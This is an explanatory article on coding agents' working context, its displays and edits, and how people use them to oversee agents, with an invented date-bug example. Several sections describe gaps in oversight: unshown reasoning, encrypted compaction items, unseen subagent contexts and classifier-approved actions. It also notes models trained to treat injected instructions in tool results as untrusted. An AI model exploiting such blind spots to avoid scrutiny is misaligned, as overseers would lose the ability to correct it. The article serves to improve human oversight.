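# Inspecting and editing a coding agent's working context as a form of real-time oversight

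## What a coding agent's working context is

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests until it finishes or someone stops it. Examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). At each step, the model works from what it learned in training and the text the program sends it. That text is the working context, or context for short. It includes the user's request, standing instructions, file contents, command output and notes from earlier sessions.

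Some agents let the user read and edit this text while the agent works, for example by deleting a document the agent should not rely on. This gives users another way to oversee the agent, besides approving each action and reviewing the code afterwards. Whether it works well depends first on how the context is put together.

### The agent's cycle

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the ordinary software that runs tools for the model and manages its context. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found this division in all of them. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a UT Austin lecture from August 2026, adds the operating system as a third layer. The model chooses a step, the harness checks whether its rules allow that step, and the operating system runs the resulting process. Nothing changes on disk until the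 harness acts, so a person can also intervene at the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list a directory. After a tool call, the harness does the work, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that final reply a turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

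Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* has a small worked case, in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first calls for a test run, and the output, with three failures, goes into the context. Next it calls for the source file and the test file, and their contents go in too. Then come an edit and a second test run, which passes, and a closing message. (Anthropic counts each of these round trips as a turn, a narrower use of the word than Bolin's.)

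The harness has to send the text again each time because the model keeps nothing between requests. Valente (2026) built Ark, a minimal agent whose main loop takes 18 lines of Python, to show this in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. Before every request, Ark assembles the system prompt, the task, the project's instruction file, an automatic summary of the files and searches so far, and the tool calls and outputs of the last four steps. It does not send older output to the model.

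Codex resends the whole conversation instead. It adds new text at the end and leaves earlier text unchanged so that OpenAI's servers can reuse computation from the previous request. Even when the user changes the working directory mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory and keeps the message with the old one. The context can therefore contain an outdated statement alongside the one that replaced it. In both designs, the harness assembles the context afresh for each request, which makes editing it possible.

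### What fills the context, and who puts it there

Models read text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word on average. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once, and the model's own output counts against it. Current Claude models offer windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. That is roughly 750,000 words. What goes into the window comes from many hands:

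| Item | Who writes it | How it gets into the context |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (general instructions to the model) | The agent's maker | The harness sends it with every request |
| Tool definitions | The agent's maker, or the maker of an add-on | The harness sends them with every request, or some only on demand |
| Instruction files | The user, the team or their organisation | The harness loads them at the start, and others when the agent opens a folder |
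| User messages | The user | The user types them |
| Source files and documents | Whoever wrote them, perhaps years ago | The model calls for them |
| Command output | The programs that the agent runs | The harness appends it |
| Stored memory | Mostly a model, in earlier sessions | The harness loads it at the start, or the model calls for it |
| Summaries | A model | The harness puts them in place of older text |

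The user's request can be a tiny part of the context. In the sample session that Anthropic uses to explain Claude Code, the context holds 7,850 tokens before the user types anything, including a 4,200-token system prompt and a 1,800-token project instruction file. The request adds 45 tokens, and four source files then add 6,900. These numbers are illustrative, but the proportions are believable, and much of this text never appears in full on the user's screen.

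Instruction files are text files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which people write build commands, conventions and rules for the agent. Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, so none replaces another. Anthropic describes their content as "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow it, but this isn't guaranteed, and if two instructions conflict, it may follow either. To block an action entirely, a user needs a setting or script that the harness applies.

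Stored memory consists of notes that the agent keeps outside the context window and reloads in later sessions. Claude Code's model writes such notes as it works, for instance after the user corrects it, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Codex can produce similar notes in the background from earlier conversations, though OpenAI's *Memories* describes the feature as off by default. Anthropic tells users that they can change or delete the files at any time, while OpenAI lets users inspect them but advises against relying on hand edits as the main control. A wrong note, like a wrong line in an instruction file, comes back session after session. The UT Austin lecture makes the same point about stale instructions and tells students to delete them.

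The harness also adds its own text, including system reminders, which are messages it inserts alongside the user's. If the model follows a rule that the user never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to each commit, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* suggests looking for the cause in a system reminder.

### Compaction and subagents

Long sessions outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier conversation and the harness replaces it with the summary. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined do this automatically once the context passes a threshold, which varies considerably between agents. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long-running software work, Claude Code compacted at about 160,000 of 200,000 tokens and Codex at about 245,000 of 272,000, both in early 2026 versions. Gemini CLI starts compacting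 at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30 per cent of the history verbatim.

Compaction loses information. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The project's main instruction file survives because the harness rereads it from disk, along with up to five files the agent has used. Codex's compaction output includes an encrypted item, unreadable to the user, that represents the model's understanding of the conversation so far. A summary could also keep a wrong conclusion but lose the document it came from, in which case deleting the document would no longer remove the error.

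The main agent can also hand part of the job to a subagent, a helper with its own context. A subagent usually starts without the main conversation and sends back only its final answer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), for example, documents OpenDev, an open-source agent that starts each subagent with an empty message history. Subagents are kept separate to save space in the main context. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. But a person who inspects the main context sees only those 420 tokens, so if the subagent misread a file, the mistake looks like a finding.

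### An invented example: the date bug

Suppose that an agent is fixing a bug in a program whose reports put some orders on the wrong day. The case is invented, and so are its numbers. The agent's context holds 60,000 tokens, in this order (the user's one-line request is too short to count):

| Item | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | 15,000 | 25% |
| Instruction file | 2,000 | 3% |
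| Outdated specification, which says that dates are in local time | 3,000 | 5% |
| Source files | 25,000 | 42% |
| Test output | 15,000 | 25% |

The project in fact uses UTC, the worldwide reference time, which is the same in every time zone and has no daylight saving. Someone switched the project to UTC long ago and never updated the specification.

This size is not unusual. The tutorial *Agentic Software Engineering* puts a single debugging session at tens of thousands of tokens. The early-2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex don't compact the context until well past 60,000 tokens, so the full specification is still in the context.

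An agent that follows the specification will probably write a fix that treats the stored dates as local time. If the test machine's clock is set to UTC, local time and UTC are the same, so every test can pass even though the reports are wrong for users in Chicago. This is a silent defect, an error in the agent's work that the available checks do not reveal.

### Three things a person can check

The user could catch this mistake in the context, in the action that the agent proposes, or in the finished code.

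Coding agents use approval prompts to ask the user for permission to take a single step. Ark, for example, displays each patch and the command that would apply it, and applies nothing without consent. In the date case, the prompt would show a few neat, apparently relevant lines of time-zone code, but not the specification behind them. Many users no longer see such prompts for most steps. In recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place by default, though users can still choose a mode that asks them. The classifier checks for problems such as hostile instructions and actions that go beyond the task, which would not include a mistaken date conversion. Users who do answer prompts all day may not read each one closely.

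Reviewing finished code can also miss defects, because reviewers may trust passing tests too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, some of whom took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. In Valente's trial, Ark failed two of ten small maintenance tasks, and both times its patch passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. Neither failure came from a misleading document. The failures show that defective code can pass visible tests, though ten tasks run once each with a small model are thin evidence about agents in general.

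Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the oversight by developers in those interviews into control beforehand (configuring the agent before the first request), planning with the agent, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards. Inspecting the context belongs partly with control beforehand, since instruction files are part of the context, and partly with real-time monitoring. Planning could also catch the date error if the plan mentions local time and the user notices. But according to the UT Austin lecture, people skim a plan when it sounds confident.

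Inspecting the context might catch an error earlier than the other checks. The false premise appears in plain words in the specification before any code depends on it, and at that point it can be fixed by removing 3,000 tokens. An hour later, the premise may be in several functions, in a new test that the agent wrote to match them, and in a stored memory.

A user who does not know that the project runs on UTC will see nothing wrong in the specification, and a user who does know might have spotted the conversion in code review anyway. Reading the context therefore helps only when a person recognises a false statement more readily than its consequences in code. Such cases are probably common, since "dates are in local time" is easier to judge than a changed function call, but this needs evidence. The context also shows only which text the model received, not which parts of it affected the output.

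### Four tests

One of Bui's design principles for OpenDev is that the developer should be able to observe and override everything the system does. An agent can nominally meet that standard and still leave its user unable to prevent the date bug. Context editing can work as oversight only if four conditions all hold.

1. The relevant item is visible. The user can find the specification in the agent's display of its context, recognise it by name and open the text. A line that reads "files: 28,000 tokens" would not do.
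2. The person notices the problem in time. On its small tasks Ark made about seven tool calls in 23 seconds, or one every three seconds or so. Somebody has to realise that the specification is out of date before the agent has built much on it.
3. The edit changes behaviour. Once the specification is gone, the agent has to write code for UTC. It may not, for instance if its own earlier messages already repeat the claim about local time.
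4. The cost in attention is bearable. The 60,000 tokens come to about 45,000 words, which is some three hours of reading at an ordinary pace, for a bug that the agent may fix in minutes. A usable check has to take a small fraction of that, and people have to be willing to go on making it after months in which it has mostly turned up nothing.

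## How tools show what the agent has read

Before a user can remove the outdated specification in the date bug, they have to find it. Coding agents offer context displays, which show what is in the context or about to enter it. They range from a single number to the complete text. The table lists six kinds, roughly from least to most detailed, and applies each to the invented case, assuming a context window of 200,000 tokens.

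| Display | What a user can learn from it | What it shows of the outdated specification |
|---|---|---|
| Token meter | How full the context window is | Nothing, only "60,000 of 200,000" |
| Breakdown by category | Which kinds of text take up the space | 3,000 of the 43,000 tokens under "messages" |
| List of files read | Whether the agent is looking in the right place | The file's name |
| Full transcript | What each step returned | Its text, if the user opens that step |
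| Exact request | What the model received, word for word | Its text, among everything else |
| Graph of steps | In what order the agent worked, and where it failed | One reading step among many |

### Meters, breakdowns and file lists

A token meter is useful mainly for judging when compaction is near, and its count is only an estimate. Anthropic once fixed a version of Claude Code that over-counted the tokens in the model's reasoning and tool calls and so compacted conversations too early.

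Claude Code's /context command shows how much of the context window each category of content takes up. Willems (2026), in *Understanding Claude Code's /context command*, lists the categories as of January: the system prompt, built-in tools, add-on tools, custom subagents, memory files (CLAUDE.md), messages, free space, and a reserve of 40,000 to 45,000 tokens for compaction and the model's output. Damask (*TIL*) used a script to run the command after each pass of a small web project and log how the context grew. One reading showed 31,400 of 200,000 tokens in use, with the category figures labeled as estimates.

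Such a breakdown is meant to save space. brewpirate's *Memory & Context* quotes the official description, which lists suggestions about "context-heavy tools, memory bloat, and capacity warnings". A 3,000-token specification would probably trigger none of these even if it were wrong, since a false statement takes up no more tokens than a true one. The specification would also be hard to locate, because the "messages" figure covers the whole conversation, including the source files and the test output.

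A list of files read is the first display that names the specification. Someone who remembers the move to UTC might see the file name and stop the agent. The list doesn't show whether the text is still in the context, since compaction may have replaced it. It may not even show whether the read returned the text. Until November 2026, when the model reread an unchanged file, Claude Code could return a short note saying the file had not changed instead of its contents. Anthropic has since removed the note, and a second read now returns the file again.

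### Transcripts, requests and step graphs

Claude Code keeps its full transcript on a separate transcript viewer screen, which users open with Ctrl+O, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. *Compact Mode Design*, a design page for the rival agent Qwen Code, describes Claude Code's arrangement as two screens, with the compact one as the default.

The compact screen leaves out most of the context. In the May 2026 version of the illustrative session that the previous section drew on, Anthropic marks each item as invisible in the terminal, mentioned in one line, or shown in full. By the end of the first task, fixing a login bug, the items total about 19,700 tokens. The terminal shows 11 per cent of these in full: the user's request, the model's explanations and the code changes. It mentions another 48 per cent only briefly, in lines such as "Read auth.ts", and does not show the remaining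 41 per cent at all. A user therefore sees most of what the agent wrote but very little of what it read. That suits someone reviewing changes, but someone looking for a false premise mainly needs to see what the agent read.

The most complete display is the request the harness sends to the model. *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (Zechner, 2025) includes requests captured from Claude Code, some of which are side calls to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, Haiku checks whether the user's message starts a new topic and, if so, writes a title of two or three words. In another, it checks a shell command before the agent runs it. These calls have their own contexts, so a user who follows only the main conversation misses them.

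Reading the exact request sent to the model settles most disagreements about what the model received. This is impractical as a routine check, because the harness may send the next request long before anyone has read the first.

A graph of steps has less text and more structure than a transcript. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) turns the logs of the Pi coding agent into a timeline with one small rectangle per step. Coloured rows distinguish searching, reading, writing and running. A graph below them separates the tokens the model wrote from those its tools returned.

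Kawamoto and colleagues had Pi try to fix one bug in Immich, an open-source photo program, ten times with the same prompt. Two of the attempts took a similar approach, but in one the agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits, and in the other it made several edits without testing any of them. This difference is obvious from the timeline but can't be seen in the final code.

In the date bug, though, the timeline would look normal, because the agent reads, edits and tests in a sensible order, and reading an outdated specification looks the same as reading a current one. Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet tested whether their timeline saves people effort compared with reading the log.

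### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to name each file as the agent read it. Version 2.1.20 collapsed those entries into lines such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press Ctrl+O to see the names. Developers complained, and by mid-February 2026 the technology press was covering the complaints. According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026), a digest of a report in The Register, developers had used the names to check security, confirm that the agent had the right context, review past conversations, and interrupt the agent before it wasted tokens.

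On the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, gave the company's reasons for the new view. At launch, the product's model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and the output had become overwhelming. Terminals also have limited space and a single font size, and some draw text very slowly. Anthropic's staff had used the new view for more than a month before its release. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, without giving figures, and conceded that Anthropic had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

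One commenter in the thread, a chief technology officer who works across a large shared codebase, explained that files containing the word "payment" can belong to quite different parts of the business. The agent starts by choosing which files to read, so this user wants to see their names in the first three seconds before moving on to other work. Another commenter asked what anyone could do with only a count of files. A third, who uses a screen reader and cannot glance at text or skip past it, had to choose between no information and all of it.

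Cherny suggested verbose mode, an existing setting for more detailed output. It was a poor substitute at the time because it printed much more than file names. cboone (2026), describing the mode in January, valued it for printing everything the model was thinking. Anthropic therefore changed verbose mode to show file paths, and moved reasoning and the output of hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at certain points) behind Ctrl+O. Full subagent output was to move there in the next release. The short lines remained the default.

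Several users still asked for a plain switch for file names, and some found the new verbose mode too wordy. People who wanted to read the reasoning now had to open the transcript, where one user could see only the last four messages without pressing another key. Cherny promised to raise that number to between 10 and 20.

A forum thread attracts annoyed people, so it can't show what share of users looked at the file names. But the technology officer's habit is about as good a check as context displays allow. It takes a few seconds, happens before any code depends on the file, and needs only a name that the user recognises. Anthropic's change made this check harder in order to reduce output that many people were presumably ignoring. Both sides had a reasonable case, and a separate setting for file names would have served them both.

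Later changes have gone in both directions. In July 2026, version 2.1.205 of Claude Code replaced the raw text of the tool call in each row of the overview of running sessions with a headline written by a classifier, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*. Some developers will trust this less. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted the summaries that agents wrote of their own work and preferred a record of observable actions. At the end of October, however, Anthropic changed its list of recently blocked actions so that users can no longer approve an action they cannot read in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window that is too short.

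### Text that users cannot read

Users do not see some parts of the context in ordinary use. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they never see the system prompt, and the terminal does not show the tool definitions and stored memory that load alongside it either. Users can open the memory files on disk if they think to. Hooks can also add text to the context without showing it in the terminal. A file can contain text that a normal view does not show, and Willison (2025) quotes a warning from Anthropic about instructions that attackers hide in documents, emails and websites.

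Users lose more when a tool hides the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and a wrong assumption may appear there first. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in 2025, it had a smaller model condense only the longest reasoning, about 5 per cent of cases. Later versions of Claude Code stopped showing even summaries by default. Cherny, posting as bcherny, pointed users to the showThinkingSummaries setting, which turns them back on. One user replied asking for the actual text, because they stop the model when they see it thinking in the wrong direction.

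The complaint reached Bloomberg on 27 May in Olson's column *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026), which drew on conversations with developers at Claude Code workshops in London. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*, the developers worried about who would be accountable when autonomous agents go wrong, and some had noticed that the latest versions no longer displayed the model's chain of thought. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication, not a lack of controls. Conversations at workshops are weak evidence of how common the worry is, but they are consistent with the February thread, in which users wrote that visible reasoning had helped them spot wrong assumptions sooner.

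How much those users lost is uncertain. A commenter in the bcherny thread pointed to Anthropic's own research, which found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. But a user who sees local time mentioned in the reasoning still has a warning of the date bug, whether or not that sentence shaped the code.

Reasoning can also disappear from the context itself. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes one such case from Anthropic's account of its spring 2026 faults. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, which "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive".

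This was one of three overlapping changes that caused six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April. Users had assumed that the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). The /context categories that Willems lists don't include reasoning, so even a user who checked would have struggled to notice that it was gone.

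Users can see that compaction has happened but not what it produced. In Anthropic's sample session, the terminal shows the message "Conversation compacted" but not the summary, which is about an eighth as long as the conversation it replaces. Compaction may also happen while the user is away. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added idle compaction to its VS Code extension and desktop app. If a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, it may continue from a summary when they send their next message. Codex's compaction output includes an encrypted item, so even someone who captured the exact request could not read everything the model carries forward.

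Subagents add contexts that the main display does not cover. In Claude Code, the main model writes the subagent's task, which Anthropic lists among the items the terminal does not show. Most subagents load the project's CLAUDE.md, but the built-in Explore and Plan agents skip it to save space. If a user adds "all dates are in UTC" to that file, an Explore subagent would not receive it, though the user might reasonably expect every part of the agent to. Since November 2026, users have been able to find finished subagents under the /tasks command, reopen one and send it a message, so they can at least follow up on a finding that looks wrong.

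### Two tests with users

Better displays seem to help people understand what an agent did. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which adds a step graph to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each step is a node whose icon shows the type of action and whose size shows how long it took. Failed steps are red. Users can hover over a node to see its inputs and output, or click it to jump to the matching place in the conversation.

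For their test, Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error lay, or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered all ten questions online. Each person saw five excerpts as step graphs and five as OpenCode's ordinary terminal output, and a second version of the questionnaire swapped the format of each excerpt.

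| | Step graph | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

With 100 answers in each condition, participants made 5 mistakes in one and 24 in the other, and the condition with fewer mistakes took less than half the time. These differences are too large to put down to chance. The setting was rather helpful, though, because each participant had a short excerpt, a question that directed their attention and a set of answers to choose from. Catching an error during work is a different task from answering a question about a trace, since a developer with a running agent has none of these aids and must first suspect that something is wrong.

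VibeTrace is also strongest on errors that leave visible signs. In a separate trial with eight expert users, one participant opened three red nodes and then a closing summary, and found that the agent had failed to write a web page because it had no access to the file-writing tool. Another, who had asked for a meal-suggestion app, noticed in the finished app that the agent had picked the wrong visual style, and then used the graph to go back to the step before development began. In the case of the date bug, the graph would show no red nodes, because the agent opened the specification successfully.

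The expert users did not watch the graph continuously either. They typically started from the conversation, looked for the relevant part of the run, and then opened the details. Yan and colleagues conclude that a trace display works best for answering specific questions. That is a sensible design goal, but users still have to think of the questions themselves.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real work. Its graph shows the project instead of the agent's steps. A model sorts the code into at most eight modules by function, such as "budget tracking", and draws labelled arrows between them. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files and stays highlighted after a change. The user can see which part of the project the agent is reading, but not the text it receives.

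Sixteen developers, eight with the graph and eight with chat alone, used the same agent to make three successive changes to a copy of Python-Markdown, a text-formatting library. They had 15 minutes for each change. Afterwards they took a test on how the code worked, with their display still open.

On the main part of the test, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without. Chou and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 (every chat user outscored every graph user) to +1 (the reverse). It was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.53, so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The groups did seem to learn different things. Each group earned 44 points in total on this part, but the graph users earned 37 of theirs for relationships between components, compared with 27 for the chat users, who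 did better on exact locations in the code. That difference is plausible given what the graph displays, but with eight people in each group, the evidence for it is weak.

The clearest difference was in pace. Chat users took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the second and third tasks than on the first, while graph users took 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison and leave it for a later study to test. Graph users also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median score of 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 18 for chat users.

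These results don't measure whether anyone caught a mistake. All 48 attempts passed their acceptance tests, and participants in both groups described pasting the task straight into the chat. The logs provide more information about oversight. Graph users mostly clicked on modules to see their contents, and sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. On 19 occasions the graph marked the modules the agent had just changed, and on 9 of those the participant looked into an affected part before making the next request. Some participants wanted code comparisons or independent tests, which the graph did not provide. All eight participants acknowledged accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

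## How a user can edit the context, and what each edit does

A user who has found the outdated specification can correct, remove or replace it in several ways, which differ in what they leave in the context.

The idea is older than today's coding agents. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) presented a chat program, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that displayed each message as an object the user could hide, edit, delete, drag to another position, merge with others into a summary, or share with a second conversation. Hidden messages turned grey, and the user could bring them back. The screen showed the user what the model received. Huang and colleagues left user studies for later, so their program shows that this kind of editing is possible, but not whether it helps. The code editor Zed offered something similar in its text threads, where the conversation was a document and the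 user could edit any part of it, including the model's replies.

Editing individual messages suits a chat, where removing one rarely breaks another. A coding agent's context has more dependencies. Each piece of command output is the result of a particular tool call, and the agent has usually changed files by the time a user edits the text that led to the changes.

### Eight edits

| Edit | What the model receives at its next step | What remains of the old text |
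|---|---|---|
| Add a correction | Everything as before, with the correction at the end | All of it |
| Delete an item | The context without the item, perhaps with a placeholder | Later text that repeats it, and the file it came from |
| Rewrite an item | The new wording in the old place | The same as after a deletion |
| Pin an item | The same text as before | All of it, including after later trimming |
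| Summarise a stretch | A summary in place of that stretch | Whatever the summary repeats, and the originals in the saved transcript |
| Rewind | The text before the chosen point, plus a new message | Any changes to files that the rewind does not undo |
| Fork | A copy of the text up to the chosen point | All of it, in the old session |
| Change an instruction file or stored memory | Possibly the old version, until the harness loads the file again | The copy already in the context |

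Rewriting the specification may be better than deleting it, because the rest of its 3,000 tokens could be correct. The user would change only "local time" to "UTC". But the context would then contain output that no tool ever returned, and anyone who later read the session to find out what went wrong would see a correct specification. Correcting the file on disk and asking the agent to read it again avoids this problem. The old version stays in the context, followed by the new one, and later sessions get the right file.

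Pinning makes no difference until the harness or the provider starts trimming. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one kind, which developers can switch on. With the default settings, Anthropic's servers clear the oldest tool results once a conversation passes 100,000 tokens and keep the latest three. A developer can exempt a tool by name, but not a single result, so protecting one file means protecting everything the agent reads with the same tool.

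Xu (2025), in *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents*, proposed pins for single items. Users would see the agent's memories on a timeline and could pin one, strike it through, or have the model condense it. Behind the timeline, each memory has a score:

S = αR + βE + γU

R is higher for more recent memories, E measures similarity to the current task, and U is the user's rating, from 0 for "forget" to a maximum for "keep". The weights α, β and γ are adjustable. The algorithm deletes a memory when S falls below a threshold.

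Xu tested the system only in simulation, but the formula has a clear weakness. Striking a memory through sets U to 0 and leaves R and E unchanged. The outdated specification is recent and closely related to a date bug. If all three weights are 1, R is 1 and E is 0.9, it still scores 1.9 when struck out, and it survives if the threshold is, say, 1.5. Xu intends a struck-out memory to be removed at once, but the published algorithm checks only the score, which an instruction to forget something should override.

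Summarising gives the user only partial control, because the model writes the summary. Claude Code lets the user summarise everything before or after a chosen message and type instructions for the summary, such as "leave out what the specification says about dates". Without such an instruction, the false claim may well survive. The default summary prompt in Anthropic's developer kit calls for "technical constraints or requirements uncovered", and a rule about how the project stores dates would fit that description. The original messages also stay in the saved transcript, where, Anthropic notes, the model can still look up the details.

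Clearing can even make a false claim last longer. If a developer combines it with Anthropic's memory tool, the model receives a warning as the context approaches the threshold, so it can first save important information to memory files. It could save the false claim about local time, which would then remain in those files after the session ends.

If a user edits an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md mid-session, the model may not receive the new version until after compaction or in a new session. Much the same applies to stored memory that the harness loads at the start of a session. If a correction is needed immediately, the user can also type it into the conversation.

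### Appending and deleting in the date bug

Suppose the agent has read the specification and the source files, run the tests, and written a first version of the fix. While working, it remarked, "The specification confirms local time, so I will convert before grouping orders by day." The remark is about twenty tokens long, too short to show up in the context breakdown.

If the user types "dates are UTC", the model receives the same 60,000 tokens as before, with the correction at the end. The context now contains two incompatible statements about dates, about 40,000 tokens apart, and the model has to infer that the later one is right. "Dates are UTC, and the specification is out of date" would be a better message because it identifies which document is wrong.

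In the other version, the user deletes the specification and types nothing. The model receives 57,000 tokens.

| | After appending "dates are UTC" | After deleting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Specification's text in the context | Present | Gone |
| Agent's remark about local time | Present | Present |
| Code already written | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Specification file on disk | Unchanged | Unchanged, and the agent may read it again |
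| Statement that dates are in UTC | At the end of the context | None, unless the source files contain one |

Deleting the false statement does not supply the true one. The agent's remark is now the clearest statement about dates in the context, and the new code, which is both in the file and in the tool call that wrote it, agrees with the remark. An agent checking its work may open the specification again, particularly if the harness indicates that something is missing. Anthropic's automatic clearing, for example, replaces the result with a placeholder and by default keeps the call that requested the file. A second read would put all 3,000 tokens back.

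The user therefore does best to combine the two edits by deleting the specification, stating that dates are in UTC, and having the agent undo its conversion code. Correcting the file on disk keeps the problem from coming back. If the user acts before the agent has written anything, there is no remark or code to undo.

Whether an appended message works can depend on how the harness passes it to the model. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* recommends that, for most of its models, the harness relay anything the user types during a task as a system message after the next tool result. A system message is treated as coming from the operator and takes priority over user messages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, however, can ignore a correction placed there. Anthropic trained them to resist hostile instructions in tool results, and they may treat a system message directly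 after a result as untrusted text. For these two models, the harness has to put the correction in a user message instead. A user who typed "dates are UTC" and saw no change couldn't tell that the harness had put the message in the wrong place.

### Going back to an earlier step

Rewinding removes the agent's later statements along with the text that prompted them. In Claude Code, the user presses Esc twice or types /rewind, picks one of their earlier messages, and chooses whether to restore the conversation, the code, or both.

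The rewind menu lets the user return to their own earlier messages, but not to the agent's individual steps. In the date bug example, the user has sent only one request, and the agent read the specification while working on it. The user can therefore only rewind to the start, when the context held about 17,000 tokens. This discards the source files along with the specification and the remark about local time. Claude Code puts the original request back in the input field, so the user can add "dates are UTC, ignore the specification" and send it again.

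When the agent has worked from a false premise, it makes sense to restore both the conversation and the code. If the user restores only the conversation, the agent has no record of having written the local-time conversion and may take it for an established part of the project. If the user restores only the code, the agent still has all its original reasons to write the same code again.

Even then, some changes remain, because Claude Code tracks the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands or, in most cases, by subagents. If the agent had run a script to convert the stored dates, rewinding would leave them converted. Anthropic tells users to keep relying on version control for permanent history. Bui reports that OpenDev similarly saves the full conversation to a file and logs file changes for rollback, but does not save its subagents' messages.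 A user who suspects a subagent misread something therefore has no saved record to check.

In Claude Code, the user can fork a session to try another approach while the original stays intact. For the date bug, this allows a fair comparison between one branch with the specification and one without, both starting from the same point. The two branches still need separate copies of the code, or each will overwrite the other's work.

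AGDebugger, a research tool for teams of agents, allows finer control (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). It saves each agent's state before every message. When the user edits an old message, the tool restores the saved state from before that message, opens a new session and delivers the edited version as if an agent had written it. An overview shows each session as a column of small rectangles, so the user can see where the sessions diverge.

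Restoring the state exactly is often impossible. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger records the page's address and the position on the page, but not everything running inside the browser. Epperson and colleagues call this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before it continues. They also note that a reset cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

### Tool calls, running steps and signed reasoning

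Harnesses can't rearrange the context freely, because a tool call and its result have to stay together. Anthropic's servers reject a request that has another message between them. To delete the specification from the context, a harness must therefore either remove the call as well or put something in the result's place. Removing both erases the record that the agent opened the file, while a placeholder preserves that record but may lead the agent to read the file again.

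An edit that arrives while a step is running cannot affect a request that the model is already processing. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI systems, a human operator can type a message, which waits until the agent's next step, or press Esc to interrupt the current one (UK AISI, *Agent Intervention*). If the interruption cuts off a tool call, Inspect writes a substitute result marked "cancelled" so that the call still has a matching result.

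Operators of Inspect can add messages but not rewrite the history, and the log labels each added message as coming from an operator. This is the right design for tests, since the log has to show what the agent received and when. But adding a message would not remove the outdated specification.

Claude Code has a third approach for agents running in the background. Since 3 November 2026, a message from the main agent to one of these agents no longer has to wait for a long command to finish, because the harness moves the command into the background, where it keeps running. A correction therefore arrives sooner, but a script that is writing wrong dates would keep writing them.

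The tightest limit on editing concerns the model's reasoning. Anthropic's servers return it to the harness in thinking blocks, each with a signature that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends the blocks back with later requests so the model can build on them. On some models the servers now also check that the text before each block hasn't changed since the model produced the block. If the harness has changed the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped.

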